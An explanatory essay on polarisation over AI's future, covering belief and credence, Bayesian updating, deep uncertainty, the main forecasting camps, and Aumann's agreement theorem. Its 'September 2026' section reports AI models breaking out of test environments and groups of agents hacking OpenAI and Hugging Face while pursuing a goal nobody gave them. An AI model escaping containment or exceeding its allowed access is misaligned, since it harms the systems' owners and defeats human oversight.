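# Polarisation over AI progress, and how to hold views about an uncertain technological future

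## What polarisation, belief and hypothesis mean

People who follow artificial intelligence closely look at the same systems and expect very different futures. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead writer of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over AI research within a few years, then improve very fast and become more important than any earlier technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect large effects that arrive gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. The two teams compare these expectations in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Ignorance does not explain the disagreement. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) doubts the faster forecast but describes many of the people who take it seriously as very smart and very well informed.

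The dispute over AI may be mainly about how technologies change societies, which is a matter of history and philosophy as much as engineering, as Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable*. They also point out that whether AI will transform society is separate from, and comes before, the question of whether the transformation will help or harm. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease and someone who expects it to kill everyone agree that it will transform society.

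The dispute raises three questions. Why did informed people split in this way? Can both sides be reasonable? And does the evidence support believing claims about AI's future, assigning them probabilities, or taking a more provisional attitude towards them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss, and "p(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI causes one. Usage varies, so two people who give different dates for "AGI" may be predicting different events. The two teams writing in Asterisk, for example, set a higher bar with "strong AGI", which they used for systems that can do virtually everything people do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Narayanan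 and Kapoor added that being strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment, and that no laboratory could therefore build it by scaling up a model.

### Spread, sorting and hostility

"Polarisation" is even more ambiguous. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of the word and warns that the list is incomplete. Three broad meanings are enough for the AI debate: opinions can spread towards the extremes, opinions can line up with group membership (sorting), and the groups can come to dislike each other.

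The simplest measure of spread is the distance between the highest and lowest answers, which two people with extreme views can widen even if nobody else changes their answer. Bramson and colleagues use "dispersion" for measures that include everyone's answer, such as the average distance from the mean. Neither requires dividing people into groups. Measuring sorting requires an analyst to divide people first, by profession, region or party, and then compare the groups.

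Suppose ten people, five from each of two professions, each estimate the probability that AGI will exist by 2035. They also each rate both professions from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The invented figures below start with a mild disagreement and then increase one kind of polarisation at a time.

| | Profession A (%) | Profession B (%) | Average distance from the mean | Gap between the professions' averages | Warmth to own profession minus warmth to the other |
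|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| More spread | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| More sorting | 50, 60, 60, 70, 70 | 30, 30, 40, 40, 50 | 12 | 24 | 10 |
| More hostility | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 12 | 0 | 50 |

The sorting row contains the same ten answers as the starting row, but different people give them, so a pollster who published the overall distribution would report no change. In the hostility row, nobody has changed their mind about AI.

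Something close to this happened in American politics. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, used election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to compare people's identities with their positions on issues. Over recent decades, more Democrats had come to call themselves liberals, and more Republicans to call themselves conservatives. Mason found that this alignment, which she calls sorting, strengthened people's attachment to their party and raised bias, activism and anger, while positions on the issues polarised much less. She describes a country that "agrees on many things but is bitterly divided nonetheless". Sorting concerns what people call themselves, which is less specific than their views on particular policies.

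Political scientists call hostility between such groups affective polarisation. They usually measure it with the warmth scale in the last column of the table. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average gap between Americans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. The gap grew because people cooled towards the other party, not because they grew fonder of their own.

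Other measures are harder to interpret. In 1960, 4–5% of Americans said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party; by 2010, a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. But Iyengar and colleagues note that people in a later experiment objected much less when they learned that the prospective spouse hardly cared about politics, so part of what looks like hatred of the other party is dread of political arguments.

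None of these figures automatically applies to AI, but the three meanings do, and they can diverge there too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI until the resulting systems outperform any human expert. Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Their opinions differed on this question, but Patel, who had expected a debate, found that they agreed on far more than he had thought.

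The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the warnings about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, joking that he had proposed a public debate because Californian law forbids duels. He also called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable", an accusation that looks sincere.

Researchers also face pressure to sort themselves into camps. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of machine-learning researchers that each of them now has to decide which camp they are in, or where they stand between the camps, because this affects how they should spend the next few years of their careers.

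### Belief, credence and hypothesis

There are at least three ways to hold the claim that AI systems will carry out AI research without human help by the end of 2028.

The first is to believe it. Jackson's *The relationship between belief and credence* describes belief as taking something to be the case, as opposed to disbelieving it or staying undecided. A student who believes the 2028 claim treats the question as settled for now. She drops her plan for a doctorate in machine learning and does not keep reconsidering the question.

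A forecaster might instead give the claim a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, such as 0.55. One way to interpret this number is through betting. The forecaster should be willing to pay up to $55 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim turns out true. Betting also shows why credences have to be consistent with each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. That person will pay $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket on its denial, or $105 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay $100, so the person loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

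A researcher might instead hold the claim as a hypothesis. In *Rational Hypothesis*, Palmira uses the word for an attitude in which a person leans towards a claim and lets it direct further inquiry, while the question stays open. The researcher would look for the signs of acceleration that should appear if the 2028 claim is true, and would defend the claim in seminars without calling it established. Holding a hypothesis in this sense requires leaning towards it, whereas a devil's advocate can assume a premise they think is false for the sake of argument. Palmira's book *The rational inquirer* combines this attitude with a duty to double-check one's conclusion when an equally competent person disagrees.

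Jackson reviews several puzzles for the view that belief is just a high credence. In one, a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, so you should be 99% confident that your ticket will lose. If you should also believe that it will lose, you should believe the same of every other ticket, and then apparently that all of them will lose, though you know that one will win. Many philosophers conclude that a high credence is not enough for belief. Others maintain that it is enough, but deny that a person who believes each of many claims must also believe them all together.

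In another puzzle, a phone vanishes from a room where the only people were Jake and Barbara. Suppose men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. This statistic supports a credence of about 0.91 that Jake took it, yet it seems wrong to believe that he did, since there is no evidence about him in particular. Arguments about AI often rely on general statistics in the same way. For example, most past technologies took decades to spread. This may justify high confidence that AI will too, but it is less clear whether it justifies treating the question as closed.

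The opposite mismatch is also possible. Someone who writes a careful book may believe every sentence in it and still think the book probably contains an error. Similarly, a reader can think each step in a detailed scenario of AI's next decade is likely and still expect the whole scenario not to happen. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the probability that all ten happen is about 35%.

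### Calibration and Bayes' rule

A credence can be good or bad before anyone knows the outcome, but outcomes let other people test it. Calibration is how closely credences match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability come true. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and it is only one of several virtues in a forecaster. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

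Bayes' rule tells people how far to move a credence when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

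*Bayesian Updating* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2022) gives the standard medical example. A disease affects 0.5% of people, and a test detects it in 99% of those who have it but wrongly flags 2% of those who do not. The prior odds of disease are about 0.005, and the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.99 ÷ 0.02, or roughly 50. A positive result multiplies the odds by that ratio, raising them to about 1 to 4, so the patient is still probably healthy.

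Erdil's figure of 20% for an intelligence explosion is odds of 1 to 4. If a laboratory published a result that was three times as likely with an explosion coming as without one (the three is invented), the rule would raise those odds to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or 43%. The same result would move someone who started at 50% from even odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 30 to 32 percentage points, so one modest result need not bring them closer. Enough shared evidence does, and after four independent results of that strength they would be at 95% and 99%. These figures assume that they agree on how strong the evidence is, which people in the AI debate often do not.

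The rule doesn't specify which credences to start with. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and they disagree about how to solve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any starting credences that are consistent with one another. Objective Bayesians also require them to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Williams starts with a low prior for the faster forecast, reasoning that crazy things rarely happen.

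Odds also show how little a single outcome settles between two forecasters. Erdil gives an 80% chance that there will be no intelligence explosion by 2029, and Kokotajlo gives less than 50%. If none has happened by then, the outcome will favour Erdil's forecast by a factor of a little more than 1.6. An explosion before then would favour Kokotajlo's by a factor of more than 2.5. Either outcome should somewhat change an onlooker's opinion of the two men, but neither would come close to proving that one of them reasoned badly.

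### Risk and deep uncertainty

All of this takes for granted that the numbers exist. Two economists questioned that in books published in the same year, 1921.

Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A champagne maker knows from experience what share of his bottles will burst, though not which ones, so he can enter the loss in his accounts as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no large set of similar decisions from which to calculate a frequency. He forms an estimate, and then perhaps some idea of how far to trust it.

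In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between a claim and the evidence for it, and denied that this relation always has a numerical value. He thought some probabilities cannot even be ranked against each other. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than dry weather, nor less likely, nor equally likely. In 1937 he listed the obsolescence of a new invention among the things about which "we simply do not know".

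Deep uncertainty is a later and broader term for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or the right model of how things work. The AI dispute arguably involves all three. Nobody has a complete list of what superintelligence might do. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the probabilities because they disagree about the model. Erdil told Patel that their main difference is over whether AI systems working with a fixed amount of computing hardware could keep making AI research more efficient by many orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor use a third model, in which feedback from the real world determines how fast AI progresses.

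A person in that position can still write down "20%". Knight and Keynes give reasons to question what the figure means, since there are no past intelligence explosions to count. Bayesians answer that people have to act anyway, and that the odds at which someone would bet reveal a credence even if they have never put a number on it. This works less well for people who hate gambling, who may turn down a cheap bet on something they are almost sure of.

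## The main camps and what each expects

Fisher and Severini sort people in the AI debate by whether they expect AI to transform society, leaving aside whether it will help or harm. They call people who think AGI is coming and will remake society "transformationalists", and use "skeptics" for a looser group who doubt that AI can or will meet those expectations.

Each camp has a strong and a weak version, depending on how much its members think anyone can know about the distant future. Strong transformationalists say the change is inevitable, while weak ones say it is probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but they expect slower growth or use a different model. Strong skeptics think that nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead, or that shorter forecasts deserve priority. Strong transformationalists therefore claim to know the most about the distant future, and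 strong skeptics the least.

### Curves and bottlenecks

The transformationalist case is older than today's AI. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted an inevitable technological "singularity", a point where progress becomes so fast that human life cannot go on as before. Ten years later he named three mechanisms that would bring it about: technological progress keeps accelerating, intelligent machines build more intelligent ones, and people race to create them because being first is worth so much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less certain. He made the prediction conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed.

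The inventor Ray Kurzweil defended the stronger version. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. But each technology builds on earlier ones, and he argues that the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, replies that the overall pattern is also an S-curve and Kurzweil has mistaken its steep middle for an exponential.

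While growth is still fast, it is hard to tell from the data whether it will level off. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of the exponential rate. The ceiling is also hard to estimate. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stabilise at around 72% of the population, though he offered this as a rough notion rather than a scientific prediction. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%.

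Fisher and Severini think that anyone who predicts AI's effect on society has to answer three questions, at least implicitly, and that science cannot prove any of the answers:

- Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it were? Philosophers such as John Searle doubted it decades ago.
- How far ahead is it sensible to predict? Kurzweil's trend begins with the Big Bang and runs past the 2040s, whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years.
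- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stall?

They treat the last of these as depending on whether people can invent ways around bottlenecks as fast as new ones appear. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If innovation is faster, each innovation makes the next easier and growth keeps accelerating.

Skeptics can point to a 2020 economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the world has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep making discoveries at the same speed, and only so many people can become scientists. Transformationalists can reply that AI could supply the extra effort.

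### Rapid transformation

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes that reply in detail. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence will arrive before 2030.

Their argument has four milestones, which Kokotajlo described to a journalist in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). If trends held, AI would become a superhuman coder in early 2027. By the middle of the year it would be a superhuman researcher, able to oversee teams of AI coders and make discoveries. In late 2027 or early 2028 it would know more than people about building advanced AI and would produce its own successors. He thought superintelligence would follow soon after.

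The first milestone matters so much because it would speed up research. Eli Lifland, another member of the team, told the Lawfare podcast that a superhuman coder would be as good as the best human one, but much faster and cheaper, and would make researchers significantly more productive. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates most of its research this way and makes progress at ten times the normal speed. The faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed it up again.

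These steps only require the AI to be useful inside the company that builds it, where the people in charge badly want it to work. Hospitals, courts and farms do not have to adopt anything, so this camp does not see the slow spread of earlier technologies as much of an objection.

The scenario has two endings. In one, AI exterminates humanity. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, says that in the other, a small committee controls the superintelligence and happens to use its power largely for good. The public gets access to the AI, and rapid growth and prosperity follow.

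The group keeps revising its dates. Its main milestone is now the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median, the date he thinks such an AI is as likely to arrive before as after, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again. The newer median is still more than a year later than the scenario's date for a superhuman coder.

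### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, even if its abilities keep growing quickly. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds.

In a slide talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each stage. The method is a large language model, the product is a code editor built around it, early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation is software becoming extremely personalised. Adaptation can require new laws or new ways of organising work, which no single company or user can bring about. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm done by failing to modernise it, and a cleverer program would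 not fix that by itself.

The same reasoning explains why their essay barely discusses AI that improves AI, which is central to *AI 2027*. In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving such self-improvement, but their argument did not depend on this.

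On safety, they argue that people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as their makers intend. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they warn that drastic measures against it would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather build resilience by preparing institutions to respond quickly to unforeseen harms.

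"Normal" sounds more dismissive than they intend. They expect AI to bring surprises. Few people predicted how many users would form attachments to AI companions, for example. They say their view counts as skeptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble.

In Fisher and Severini's scheme, they fall somewhere between the camps. They expect profound change, as transformationalists do, but like strong skeptics they refuse to predict beyond a certain point, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories but not for computers. They have not put probabilities on their predictions.

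News about models should therefore hardly affect this view. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay. They thought it misplaced, since they had never predicted that AI's abilities would stop improving, and wrote that a breakthrough should not count against them either. Testing the core of their thesis requires watching how fast organisations change, which takes longer to measure than a benchmark score.

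### Likely catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, set out the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until a modern system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Its good performance in training does not reveal them either, because many different goals could produce the same performance.

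Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because, in their environment, it helped them pass on their genes. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy inherited desires without helping to pass on genes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's wants to similarly diverge from what it was trained for once it has new powers and options.

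Such an AI could come into conflict with people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody around who can switch the system off. They also think people would lose the conflict, even if nobody can say how. A beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

Engineers usually make technology safe by learning from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence rules this out, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it, and methods that work on weaker systems may not work on stronger ones. They conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They want governments to agree to stop anyone from building it.

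Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence it starts from. Others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accept that idea but think careful developers can shape an AI's goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and objects to treating it as fixed.

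Many people who fear catastrophe are also much less sure of it than Yudkowsky, who thinks it nearly certain. Elon Musk has long put the chance of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20%. Even a 10% chance of everyone dying would justify spending a great deal to avoid it.

### Acceleration

Accelerationists start from the argument that if AI will speed up medicine and raise living standards, every year of delay withholds those benefits from people who need them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote bluntly in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI down will kill people. Amodei is not an accelerationist, but he gives a personal example of the stakes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he recalls that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later.

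Andreessen also thinks the dangers are overblown. In another 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is software that people build, own and control, and that it didn't evolve to want to survive as living things did.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from evolution. They argue that any process that selects for performance, including training, can produce wants that nobody chose. So part of this dispute is about whether a trained system can have goals of its own in any sense that matters, which is a narrower question than whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about technology.

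Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, separates "effective accelerationists" from the "tech right". Both want AI developed fast and with little regulation, but the tech right adds the nationalist argument that China may overtake American companies if American rules slow them down. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, opposes regulation for a different reason, arguing that only large companies can absorb the costs.

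This last argument easily turns into a charge of bad faith. Andreessen divides the pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", by which he means executives who would profit from rules that shut out new competitors.

Accelerationists are transformationalists too. Andreessen has called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes the phrase as an example of treating AI less as a technology than as a substance that will dissolve the faults of human institutions.

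### Harms that already exist

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others in AI ethics want society to focus first on what AI is already doing. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the flaws of large language models. According to Texas Public Radio, the camp is concerned that facial recognition and hiring systems can repeat the prejudices in their training data, that companies can use AI to exploit workers, and that governments can use it for mass surveillance. It is also concerned about environmental harm from data centres, military interest in autonomous weapons, and how much power a few technology firms are gaining.

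These harms already have victims, and companies could be held responsible for them. This camp argues that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence draws attention away from those victims and companies. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others objected that the letter focused on hypothetical future threats and ignored present misuse, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

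In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Emile Torres went further and objected to any attempt to build AGI. They argue that engineers can properly test a tool with a defined purpose, but not a system that is supposed to do everything. They also trace the enthusiasm for AGI to a political ideology that they consider friendly to authoritarianism and a new kind of eugenics.

A person may think superintelligence is a real danger and still accept this case's argument that regulators should give priority to people suffering now. The claim that one concern distracts from the other goes further, since it holds only if the two compete for limited public attention.

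### Why the camps do not form a line

Newspapers often arrange these views on a scale from fear to enthusiasm. Three of the camps are enough to show why that fails.

| Issue | Likely catastrophe | Acceleration | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI on course to transform the world as no earlier technology has? | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Should the law restrain AI companies? | Yes | No | Yes |
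| Should fear of extinction guide AI policy? | Yes | No | No |

Each of the three camps disagrees with the other two on one question. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to become enormously powerful, an expectation Gebru distrusts. Gebru and Yudkowsky both want to restrain AI companies. Gebru and Andreessen both think fear of extinction is a poor basis for policy. The camps therefore don't fit on a single scale, because the middle camp on such a scale would always agree with at least one of the others on a yes-or-no question.

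These answers are simplified, and other groups fit them only roughly. Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to the present-harms camp on the first and third issues. On the second, they want new policies but oppose drastic ones.

Political parties do not match the camps in the table either. In September 2026 the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both demanded restrictions on AI at the same Washington conference. But Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI.

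The labels also depend on who applies them. An AFP guide in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, counts Amodei among the "doomers". But Amodei (2026) had warned against "doomerism" that January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, meaning treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay caricatured people like him.

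### September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In the most serious case, groups of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon said many people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures sound calmer in public than in private.

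In posts reproduced in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but felt they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

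Coxon's account is good evidence of what some insiders fear, but weaker evidence of what the companies have done. He spent only four months at Anthropic and left before he owned any of its shares, so he had nothing to gain by making its products sound powerful. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. He worried about what the pressure to win would lead it to do later.

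Four days after the resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody gave them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

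His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei had not supported the pause proposed in 2023, and he still thought it would have made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out attacks in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argued that an extra year or two would now let researchers study the actual problem.

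A New York Times article, reprinted in Business Standard as *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, grouped prominent people by their positions. Among executives, it put Amodei in the group that wants to slow down and said two others had changed position.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a statement on the risk of extinction and told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was describing technological change as gradual and manageable. He later agreed with Amodei and promised outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model for a little over two weeks.

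Musk had warned about AI for years, then founded an AI company and joined an administration that opposed regulation. He now wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from public release. Holding back releases would be much less than Amodei had asked for.

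The Times placed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the middle. He said Amodei's direction was correct but the details needed work. The newspaper put Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, the Trump adviser David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang in the group that favours speeding up. Sacks objected that the laboratories calling for a slower pace are themselves setting the pace. Trump rejected the executives' calls within days.

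These shifts were mostly about what to do. Amodei was already a transformationalist in January, when he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He now thought that the power was arriving faster and that better safety research would not be enough without more time. He did not join those who want to stop, and in a follow-up essay that November he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit outside evaluators and observe speed limits on AI that improves itself.

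## The view that lasting disagreement shows someone is reasoning badly

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, and each knows what the other thinks. Some economists and philosophers hold that two people who reasoned well and respected each other's judgement could not keep disagreeing like this for long. Their case rests partly on a theorem and partly on everyday examples, such as splitting a restaurant bill.

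### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Their priors are the credences they had before either received any private evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have quite different evidence and never show it to each other.

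Suppose someone hides a ball under one of four cups in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and each cup is equally likely to hold it. Anna and Ben want to know whether it is under an end cup, 1 or 4. Anna learns which half of the row the ball is in. Ben learns only whether it is under cup 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other got. The ball is under cup 1.

- Anna knows it is under cup 1 or 2, so she says 50%. This tells Ben nothing, because she would have said 50% for either half.
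- Ben knows it is not under cup 4, which leaves three cups, one of them an end cup. He says 33%.
- Anna says 50% again, and this time Ben learns something. If her hint had been "the right half", his answer would have ruled out cup 4 for her and left only cup 3, and she would have dropped to zero. So the ball is not under cup 3, and Ben moves to 50%.

They now agree, though neither has revealed a hint.

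The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) give an informal version of the general proof in *Are Disagreements Honest?*. John and Mary glimpse a car speeding away and estimate its age. Suppose it is common knowledge that John says five years and Mary says three. This could happen in many situations, such as John having a clear view or knowing a lot about cars. But he says five in every one of them, so anyone who shared his prior and knew only that one of these situations was real should also say five. The same reasoning about Mary gives three. One prior and one piece of information cannot produce two different estimates, so it cannot be common knowledge that John says five and Mary says three.

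Theorists have weakened most of the assumptions, including the unrealistic one that people have endless layers of knowledge about each other. According to Cowen and Hanson, John and Mary's estimates must be nearly equal even if they are only nearly sure of each other's honesty and opinions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two such reasoners have more than a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10% after exchanging about a thousand bits, or roughly one sentence of text.

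Their conversation would sound odd to most people, because Mary could not predict whether John's next estimate would be higher or lower than the one she had just given. If she could, she should already have moved her own estimate in that direction. In the AI debate such predictions are easy, since people expect Yudkowsky's next estimate of the danger to be higher than Andreessen's.

### Different priors and self-flattery

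The theorem depends on the common prior. If Ben had started out thinking cup 1 ten times as likely as each of the others, he would have ended the same conversation at 91% and Anna at 50%, with nothing left to learn from each other. Actual disagreements often look like this. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) report that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and keep disagreeing even when everyone involved knows about the disagreement.

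The obvious reply to Aumann is that the AI camps have different priors. Whether that excuses them depends on which priors are rational, which is an unsolved problem. Cowen and Hanson therefore ask the easier question of whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others. They call a disagreement dishonest if it exists mainly because people break those standards, even if those people sincerely believe what they say.

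Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson think most disagreements are dishonest. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People readily criticise this self-flattery in others. If everyone starts out trusting their own reasoning more than other people's, without evidence that it is better, any chance difference in how two people first encountered a topic can become a permanent dispute.

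Cowen and Hanson also report an argument about where priors come from. Suppose one forecaster expects slow change because she trained as a historian, and another expects fast change because he trained as a programmer. Some of that difference comes from knowledge, which they can share. The rest comes from habits of mind, and each could easily have picked up the other's habits from the other's teachers. It is hard to see why either should trust their own habits more just because they have them.

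This view works better as a challenge to individuals than as a diagnosis of the AI debate. Williams's low prior for dramatic forecasts, for example, doesn't flatter him. The evidence that almost nobody meets the standard is also weak. Cowen and Hanson calculate that if one in ten thousand of two million academics met it, and each academic had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs should have stopped disagreeing in this way. They know of no such pairs, but ten among two million people would be easy to miss, and they don't describe looking for any.

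### Moving towards a peer

Several philosophers reach a similar conclusion without assuming a common prior. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines splitting a restaurant bill with four friends. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. The two have done this many times, and each has been right in about half of their disagreements. Neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks he should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

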